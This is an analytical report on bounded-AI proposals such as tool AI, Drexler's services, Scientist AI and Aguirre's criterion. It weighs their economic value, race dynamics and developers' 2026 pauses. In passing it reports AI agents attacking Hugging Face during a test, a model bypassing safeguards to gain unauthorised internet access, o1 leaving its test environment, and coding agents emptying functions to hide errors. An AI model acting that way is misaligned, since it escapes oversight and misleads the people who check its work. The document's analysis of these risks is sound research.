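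He also allows several components to form a highly general and capable system, provided that people can monitor how the components work together and make the key decisions. Where a component acts by itself, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee would include a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He supports limits on computing power and liability laws to enforce the rule.

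This rule is easier to explain than a capability profile with hundreds of dimensions, but it has no natural dividing line. For example, whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face were general and capable enough to be prohibited depends on which tasks and people they are compared with. To address this, Aguirre proposes demanding stronger guarantees as a system approaches the limit, so that a regulator doesn't have to find the exact point at which it becomes dangerous.

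Aguirre's rule and Bounded AI treat oracles differently. The rule could permit a highly intelligent, general oracle because an oracle doesn't act. Bagiński and Shovelain would also want evidence that it couldn't manipulate its users or give somebody the means to cause a catastrophe. But they would let a system act with considerable independence inside a narrow domain.

Microsoft AI has expressed a similar aim in less detail. In November 2025, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence". He described this as AI that solves particular problems, stays within limits and serves people, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Medicine was one of his main examples. According to Microsoft, its experimental diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors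 could not consult colleagues or reference sources, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in practice.

A diagnostic system of this kind has a clear task, and a doctor can decide what to do with its answer. The general aim is harder to assess, because "within limits" doesn't specify which limits or how anyone would verify them. Suleyman acknowledged that nobody had a reassuring answer to how to keep superintelligence under control.

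### How the designs compare

| Design | What it bounds | How far developers have built it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Action, since people carry out the plans | Ordinary software such as route planners; question-answering models come close |
| Comprehensive AI Services | Task, resources and time | Many separate services, but the comprehensive collection is a forecast |
| Cognitive emulations | Reasoning style | A 2023 proposal and a 2024 roadmap, with few public technical details |
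| Guaranteed Safe AI | Effects, through proof relative to a world model | Proofs about short programs and simple properties; ARIA has funded research |
| Scientist AI | Goals and action | A research design that LawZero is developing |
| Aguirre's criterion | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | A rule for classifying systems, which many existing tools meet |
| Humanist superintelligence | Domain and autonomy | A company's stated aim, with an experimental diagnostic system |

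### Can a system that doesn't act become an agent?

Somebody else can easily add the missing ability to act. Several of Karnofsky's readers made this point in 2012, and developers now build agents from language models in this way. The model itself still only produces text, which can include a command. A program around it runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is finished.

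The same method would work with a system that only makes predictions. Suppose a program has three possible next steps and queries a Scientist AI for the probability that each will lead to a successful break-in at a bank. The Scientist AI returns 20%, 55% and 80%. The program takes the third step, reports what happened and queries it again. Together, the predictor and the program form an optimiser in Shimi's sense, even though the predictor is not trying to rob the bank, and improving the predictor's accuracy makes this optimiser more effective.

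The predictor's owner could refuse such questions, or use the same predictor to estimate the harm and block the program. These safeguards could work on a company's own servers, provided the company recognises a dangerous plan even when a user breaks it into innocent-looking questions. They wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can remove them. A tool is therefore bounded only as long as somebody controls what people connect it to. People may also have commercial reasons to turn a tool into an agent, since agents can be more useful.

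A system might also acquire reasons to influence the world without anyone building an agent around it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, lists ways this could happen to a system that answers questions. The system might manipulate users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it more predictable.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that savers will panic and empty a bank. If it says 2%, people stay calm and the true chance is 2%. If it says 99%, people rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the forecast and what happens (counting a panic as 1 and no panic as 0), so that a lower score is better. When the true chance equals the forecast p, the average score is

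p × (1 − p)

This is 0.0196 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. A system that chose its forecasts to get the best score would therefore cause the panic.

Drexler's separation of learning from use removes much of this incentive. If developers train a forecaster only on events that happened before anyone saw its forecasts, causing a panic can't have improved its score. But the incentive can return if they keep retraining it on events its own forecasts helped to cause. They could hide a random sample of forecasts from the public and train only on those, although they would then learn more slowly how well the published forecasts work.

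Bagiński and Shovelain raise the stronger possibility that an intelligent system pursuing its users' goals may modify itself to become more like an agent, because agency is useful for almost any goal. This assumes that the system already pursues results in the world, which Karnofsky and Bengio want to avoid. The concern is serious for a question-answering system that developers have trained by rewarding long-term results, and weaker for a frozen system that has learned only to predict. A buyer can't tell from a label such as "tool" which kind of training a system has had.

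### Can many bounded services act as an unbounded one?

Services could also combine into something more dangerous than any one of them, though Drexler thinks this isn't inevitable. Even if each service pursues its own goal rationally, the group needn't behave as though it had a goal. Some services can compete for the same job, and others can look for flaws in a competitor's plans. A client who distrusts one service can ask another. Drexler also points out that a fixed function can't negotiate with other systems or change its behaviour to suit their purposes.

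The protection this gives depends on how different the services are. Suppose each of two critics misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous plans will get past both, but if they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, the full 10% will.

The Hugging Face attack shows what can happen without these protections. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, but they could adapt, remember and communicate, and nearly all of them were copies of one model. The attack is good evidence that separate tasks are not enough to keep capable agents apart, and that their communication channels also need secure limits. But the agents weren't services of the kind Drexler describes, so the attack gives little reason to think that all collections of services will combine.

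Services can form an unbounded process even if they don't collude. A company might use one service to study its customers, another to design advertisements, a third to write software and a fourth to rent computers. Each job ends within an hour, but a simple scheduling program starts all four again every hour with instructions to increase revenue, and uses some of that revenue to rent more computers. Nobody has set a limit on the process as a whole, even though every service stays within its own limits.

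Drexler accepts that this kind of danger is real. People could deliberately build an agent out of services, and he considers systems that maximise money a particularly difficult case. Agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally, through something like natural selection, if the combinations of services that gain resources are the ones that survive and spread. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and calls for more research on the conditions under which services start to behave like agents.

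A single company can remedy this by applying the limits to the whole process. It could give the scheduling program a total budget and an end date, and require a person to approve any increase in computing power. Bagiński and Shovelain's specification already covers the whole deployed system for this reason. Such limits are much harder to apply when the services belong to thousands of companies that trade with each other, because no single developer can set limits for the whole system. Stopping it could require the worldwide coordination that Shimi fears people will fail to achieve.

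## Would bounded systems be as valuable?

Even if engineers can keep a system inside the Goldilocks zone, developers and customers may prefer one outside it. A system's value to society includes every benefit and harm, even harm to people who never bought it. Customers care about what the system does for them and what it costs, while developers care about profit. A bounded system could be just as good for society as an unbounded one and still make its developer less money.

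Suppose an unrestricted system would earn its developer $130 million a year and a restricted version $100 million. The unrestricted one also has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage, an average loss of $100 million a year. If earnings roughly measure the benefit, society does much better with the restricted version. But a developer with $1 billion of assets can't lose more than that, so the risk costs it only about $10 million a year on average. It can expect about $120 million a year from the unrestricted system, so it would choose that one.

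Profit also depends on development costs. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to build and serves 100 industries, while a bounded system for each industry costs $50 million. The full set would cost $5 billion, even if customers were equally satisfied with either. Drexler expects AI to automate much of the development of new services. If that cut the cost to $5 million each, the set would cost half as much as the general model. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that systems made of components people can understand may take more engineering effort than one large network. He also notes that companies already make smaller, more specialised models from large ones, because large models are expensive to run.

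### Why agents might be worth more

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only give advice will lose to agents, because agents are more useful to customers and because the freedom to act makes them more intelligent. Customers mostly want results. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means of getting there.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a programmer takes nine hours to write software and a colleague takes one hour to check it, and an AI system then replaces the programmer.

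| Speed of the AI compared with the programmer | Total time with the check | Total time without it | Speed-up from removing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times as fast | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times |

The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Gwern adds that people can become poor at checking, because they lose skills they no longer use. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just clicking on the wrong square.

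The table includes the time a check takes but not the errors it catches. An hour's delay is worthwhile if it prevents a week-long outage. Several people can also check different pieces of work at once, which raises total output even though each piece still has to wait. And chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a person doesn't have to judge whether the result is good.

Gwern's technical argument is that a system learns more when it chooses its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a compound damages cells. An AI that chooses each test can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs about ten tests. If the doses were picked at random, it would need hundreds to get close. Similarly, AlphaGo improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, after first learning to predict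 the moves in human games.

He also gives a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice. He notes that this assumes the agent can learn when not to act and operates long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. He concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

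Much of the technical argument is compatible with bounded AI, which can act independently within its domain. Many of the choices Gwern counts as agency, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a question, have no direct effect outside the computer. AlphaGo chose its own moves in training but could only play Go. The limits start to slow work down when experiments take place in the world. Bagiński and Shovelain want outside approval for each of their laboratory assistant's experiments, so it would have to wait ten times to find the toxic dose. A supervisor could avoid most of the delay by approving the whole range of doses in advance, provided all of them are safe to test.

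*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not their developers want this. If so, a developer who wants a docile tool may have to give up some effectiveness. As evidence, the page cites incidents such as OpenAI's o1 leaving its test environment to repair a broken test. These incidents show that models take initiative, but they don't show how much usefulness a developer would lose by preventing it.

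Some people go further and argue that a company will earn more the less it restricts its AI systems, until one causes a disaster. Gwern, more cautiously, expects laws and fears of rare catastrophes to slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Removing restrictions also won't necessarily raise profit, because some of them prevent mistakes that customers notice at once. A company whose agent deletes a client's records, for example, will probably lose the client. The argument is most plausible when the harms are rare or delayed, or fall on someone other than the customer.

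### Why limits might cost little

Drexler argues that the kind of general agent people fear would offer "no compelling value". People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. His collection of services would include one that coordinates the others, so customers could have the convenience of a single assistant without any one agent having every ability.

He also thinks human supervision is part of what makes a service valuable. An AI that designs a bridge has to find out how the city wants to balance cost, appearance and traffic. Asking takes time, but a design that ignores the answers is worth less to the city. This reasoning applies wherever customers' wishes are part of the problem, but it is weaker for tasks such as proving a theorem, where the goal is clear from the start.

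Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in research: taking part in the work, setting its direction, and monitoring it so they can step in if something goes wrong. Only taking part has to slow the work down. The one-hour check in the table counts as taking part, because nothing goes ahead until the colleague has finished. Monitoring avoids the wait, but the system may do harm before anybody reacts.

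Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up the most general and autonomous systems. In medicine, he would give better tools to the many talented researchers already working. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real loss, but argues that people can wait until stronger systems are safe and almost everyone will still benefit. Some people would die during the wait, however. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, a five-year delay in curing it would mean half a million deaths. His case therefore depends on whether the tools are good enough and whether the risk is large enough to justify those deaths.

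In medicine, the delay may be relatively small because other steps already take a long time. Suppose an unrestricted AI finds a promising drug in one month and a bounded one takes six, and trials then take eight years. The restrictions add only about 5% to the total time. If better AI also made trials much faster, the same five months would be a larger share of the total.

Restricting what an AI system knows can reduce its value more than restricting what it does. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars, which need a broad understanding of the world to be reliable enough for the road, even though driving seems like a narrow task. A developer who removed that understanding to make the system safer could make it less useful and more dangerous.

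### What happens when people do less of the work?

Software is a good place to test these arguments, because companies have already given agents much of the work and keep records of every change. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

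Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

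Sumner monitored the process for most of the 11 days and usually corrected the instructions instead of the code. When copies of Claude began to undo each other's work, he banned the commands responsible. When they made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty ones, he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He merged the new version only after it had passed the whole test suite of more than a million checks and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

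These limits made the agents more productive, which counts against the idea that every restriction costs money. Requiring a person to approve each line, however, would have slowed the work greatly. The finished change added about a million lines, and someone reading 500 lines an hour would have needed roughly 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them. The speed therefore depended on having a person in charge of the process without anyone reviewing the code line by line.

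That was possible because the tests could replace much of the review. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) considers the test suite crucial because it was written in a third language and could check the old and new versions the same way. Most projects have no complete, working version to copy. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the comparison with three engineers is his own. There is some independent evidence that the port works in practice. Sumner says Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the port since June, and Willison found a version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release.

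The port was one closely supervised project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a whole company, a mid-sized software firm, over a longer period. The firm's chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double productivity with AI, and he chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

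Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption and allowed for changes that affected everyone. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

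The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

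This is close to what Gwern predicted. Human review would have become a bottleneck, so the company relied on it less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But these measures are coarse and can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain. The data also don't show what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

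One company's figures show how a customer's gain can differ from an AI developer's. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code per engineer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per engineer rose about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's sales to the company therefore probably grew much faster than the company's output. The company may still have got good value, since $856 is far less than an engineer's monthly salary.

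### More code, but how much more software?

Later stages of production give a better idea of value to customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They measured commits, the individual changes that developers save, and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside a developer; and autonomous agents, which work more independently.

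| Tools developers had adopted | Cumulative increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Interactive agents | 140% |
| Autonomous agents | 180% |

Commits rose from 2.4 times the original level with interactive agents to 2.8 times with autonomous agents, a gain of about 17%. Most of the increase therefore came while a person was still working alongside the AI. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because the models also changed between generations.

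The gains were much smaller at later stages of software development. MIT Sloan reports that the increase of up to 180% in coding activity led to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. For interactive agents alone, Anna Kim of the trade publication IT Brew reports a 741% increase in lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

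They explain the gap by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. In a standard economic model that gives the two equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means

output = (½ × AI effort^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

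If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%. Raising AI effort to 2.8 and doubling human effort would bring output to about 2.3 times its original level.

This result is consistent with both Drexler's view and Gwern's. If people are deciding what to build and whether it is ready, their work is part of the value, as Drexler says, and a bounded system that leaves those decisions to them loses little. But a company that sees people limiting its output also has a reason to automate their work, as Gwern expects. The estimate doesn't show which view is right, because it describes tools that still depend on people for those steps. Total app use was also flat, which may mean that users have only so much time for apps. If so, removing the last person from production would produce more apps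 without making them more useful.

### Restricted and unrestricted systems on the same task

A direct comparison would run the same model on the same tasks with and without a restriction, and measure the benefits, delays and harm. Such tests are hard to find. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) notes that coding agents are evaluated mainly on benchmarks that involve no people, which reveal little about what human involvement adds.

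*On Autopilot?* (2026) comes closer by comparing pull requests in open-source projects. Those that a person and an AI produced together closed faster than those produced by either alone, which counts against the assumption that involving a person always slows work down. But most of the joint pull requests closed without explicit review, so their speed may reflect less scrutiny, and people may have chosen easier tasks for joint work. Closing time is also a poor measure of a pull request's value.

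Researchers have tested restrictions on knowledge more cleanly. In data-filtering experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, removing one subject from the training data barely reduced performance in the permitted domain. But a customer who also needed that subject would have to buy a second system.

In science, narrow models can perform well with little computing power. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 of the computing power that went into training GPT-4. That comparison favours AlphaFold for predicting protein structures, but a research project involves other work too. To find out whether a narrow model is as valuable as a general agent, researchers would have to compare how many useful discoveries a laboratory made with each.

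### Where would limits cost most?

Limits could make AI systems less useful on long projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps and each approval takes half a working day. Approving every step adds 50 working days, while checking the work at five evenly spaced milestones adds only two and a half. But if each step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, there is a 63% chance of at least one by the end, and up to 19 further steps may build on it before the next milestone. Automated tests can shorten the delay, as they did for Bun. A plan to enter a new market has no test suite. It also involves fields such as design, law and advertising, so a narrow system would have to keep handing the work to somebody else.

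Conflict is a harder case because delay can be fatal. If a ship has ten seconds to intercept a missile and an officer needs thirty to approve the shot, the approval comes too late. The navy can still restrict the weapon to incoming missiles within a certain distance and let a person decide when to switch it on. Nobody could interrupt each shot in time, so safety would depend mostly on the limits on what the weapon can do.

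Drexler accepts that speed will push armies and financial traders to give AI control of tactical decisions. He expects leaders to keep strategic decisions, where they have more time and good judgement matters more than speed. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a hurried leader can choose from them quickly. But tactical decisions could add up to a strategic one if two automated defences kept responding to each other before anyone on either side had time to step in. Gwern doubts that armies will keep people involved. He reports that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

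In AI research, even short delays can leave a company far behind because each improvement may speed up the next. Suppose each round of research makes a company's AI 10% more productive, and takes four weeks without human approval or five with it. After one year, a company that skips approval would be about 28% ahead of one that requires it, and after two years about 64% ahead.

Drexler replies that people can direct and monitor this research from outside without slowing it down. He also argues that work on basic AI technology need not affect the wider world directly, unlike the applications that companies later build with it. The attack on Hugging Face seriously weakens that argument, because it came from agents taking a test inside OpenAI. Monitoring from outside is safe only if the agents can't reach the wider world before somebody reacts.

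## Could developers be persuaded while rivals build unbounded systems?

A developer that can earn $130 million a year from an unrestricted system and $100 million from a restricted one has a financial reason to choose the unrestricted one. Bagiński and Shovelain hope to change that choice by improving the restricted system. They think the largest AI companies pursue AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at almost every mental task) because those companies see it as the best way to get the benefits of superintelligence. If somebody showed that bounded systems could provide enough of those benefits with little loss of short-term profit, people might stop thinking of AI development mainly as a "race to AGI". Developers might then compete to build systems whose effects they can reliably predict.

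Bagiński and Shovelain expect that, without such an alternative, companies will invest in safety only as far as short-term profit requires, which would leave them poorly prepared for the rarest and worst disasters.

### Would a good alternative be enough?

A reader of the 2025 post objected that if the world were reasonable enough to stop at bounded systems once they had delivered a lot of value, it wouldn't be rushing ahead now with such a poor understanding of AI. The reader also argued that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others will soon be able to build powerful unaligned systems, and one of them will.

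Bagiński replied that how people weigh risks against benefits depends partly on what kinds of AI are available and widely used. He thought it might be possible to change that, but didn't claim it would be easy. He may be right. On the figures above, forgoing the unrestricted system costs the developer $130 million a year if there is no alternative, but only $30 million if a restricted system is available. Some developers who wouldn't give up the larger sum may still give up the smaller one, so the present rush is weak evidence about what developers would do with a good alternative.

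His reply doesn't answer the objection about other developers. Suppose 11 developers each run an unbounded project, and each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

With ten projects the risk would be 40%. Each of the eleven developers can therefore tell itself that its own project adds only three percentage points, and that the world would be in serious danger without it.

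If five of the 11 developers stop, the risk falls to 26%, and if ten stop, it falls to 5%. But the remaining developer will probably build more than one system. If each new generation carries another 5% chance of catastrophe, the total risk returns to 43% after 11 generations, so persuading the other ten would only have delayed the danger.

The calculation also assumes that the projects fail independently. If they all share one flaw, so that either every project causes a catastrophe or none does, the joint risk is 5% from the start, and persuading ten of them to stop does not reduce it. Real developers use similar methods and data, so the true case is probably between these two extremes.

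### Stopping the others by a single act

The reader suggested using a bounded system for a pivotal act that stops others from building dangerous AI. This would stop the eleventh developer without anyone having to persuade it. But governments would protect some of the developers the system targeted, and an AI that could stop them all would be hard to keep below the upper edge of the Goldilocks zone, even if it never did anything else.

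If rivals learn that a developer plans to use its system to shut down their projects, they have more to lose by coming second, and so more reason to hurry. Milder protective measures, such as using AI to repair security flaws in widely used software, would provoke less opposition, but they would only limit the damage from an unbounded system, not prevent anyone from building one.

### A model of the race

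*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race, and one of its main quantities is how much rivals mind losing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

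A successful system is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε divided by the maximum capability. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the safety level multiplied by the enmity. Against this, the team's own system is now more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and it does so one time in n, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss are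 equal when

safety level = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Suppose there are five teams, the enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If all five chose complete safety, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. But any one of them could then gain by cutting its own safety a little, and the others would follow.

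In two other versions of the model, each team knows its own capability, or every team knows everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
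| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this example. So does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When everyone's capability is public, the team in front has to worry about the one just behind it. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to letting its rival succeed. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a small lead takes more risk than one with a large lead.

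The maximum capability also matters, because it determines how much a team gains by taking risks. In the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, raising the maximum from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% with five teams and an enmity of 1. Skill then largely decides who wins, and skimping on safety seldom changes the result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards technologies where this is true. A good bounded system might qualify if removing its limits added little to its performance.

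The model leaves out a lot. It has a single winner, whose success ends the race, but several companies now sell similar AI systems. Having several sellers may reduce the competitive pressure, since coming second can still be profitable, but it also means that more than one system can cause a catastrophe. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, and no government can punish them for it. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium, especially if they trusted each other.

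### What developers did in 2026

There is some evidence from 2026 that competition limits companies' caution. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the reasoning in the race model, where only a team with a clear lead can take full safety precautions.

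In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) recounts that a wider pause followed in September, when an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

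In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies must improve the abilities of AI models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that it was voluntary.

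Both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation and said that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including people who led capabilities work. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

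Developers gave something up by taking these steps, and OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The steps are therefore better evidence than signing a letter that developers will make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may have given up little, however. Its shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language analysis. The shares also joined a major index that day and a broker began recommending them, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for it.

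The delay also did not stop Anthropic from releasing new models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes that Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it postponed the general release of some more advanced models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay.

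### Can one company lead the others?

Amodei calls his theory of how companies persuade each other a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

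Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are a recent test of this theory. Anthropic committed in September to having them, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not provided everything they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, companies will copy a practice when it demands little of them and weaken it when it demands more. A switch to bounded systems would affect what they sell, so companies would probably copy it only if bounded systems were nearly as profitable.

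Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He believes even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate, and if he is right, the safety gains don't justify the faster race. A company that led in bounded systems would avoid some of this problem, because rivals that copied it would also copy the limits.

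### Slowing down and choosing bounded systems

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed in 2026 to building only bounded systems. Anthropic delayed its next model to improve security and alignment, but still plans to train it. Amodei describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely.

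Amodei's proposed speed limit would also slow development, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without any human involvement. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

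The comparison is a good one, because a fixed wait slows fast development more than slow development. Suppose a company needs 180 days to produce each new generation. If all its research depended on the newest model, a 14-day wait would add about 8% to that time and a 90-day wait would add 50%. If AI later cut the time to 30 days, the 14-day wait would add 47% and the 90-day wait would quadruple the total. The true effect would be smaller, since older models can continue the research during the wait. With or without the wait, the final system could be just as general and just as hard to limit.

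OpenAI's proposal is closer to a bound. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Bagiński and Shovelain also want safety to depend on limits and not only on good goals. But OpenAI's limit would apply to overall intelligence rather than particular skills, and would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

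OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in 16, its perplexity is 16. But companies can calculate perplexity per word or per piece of a word. If another company divides each word into two pieces and its model gives each correct piece a probability of one in four, that model's perplexity is 4, even though it predicts whole words no better, since ¼ × ¼ is 1/16.

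OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A single perplexity score also can't show whether a chemistry assistant is good at persuasion. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and would have to rely mostly on those to check a capability profile.

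The race model also suggests that publishing measures of capability can make a race more dangerous. In the model, teams know about each other's capabilities but can't make their safety levels depend on one another. Publishing only perplexity would mostly show companies who was ahead. OpenAI argues for shared standards because a laboratory that slows down can't tell whether others are doing the same. If companies published enough about their precautions to make an agreement enforceable, more information could reduce the danger.

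OpenAI wants the first threshold, which concerns interruptibility, to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Diario TI adds that OpenAI has not specified where that threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

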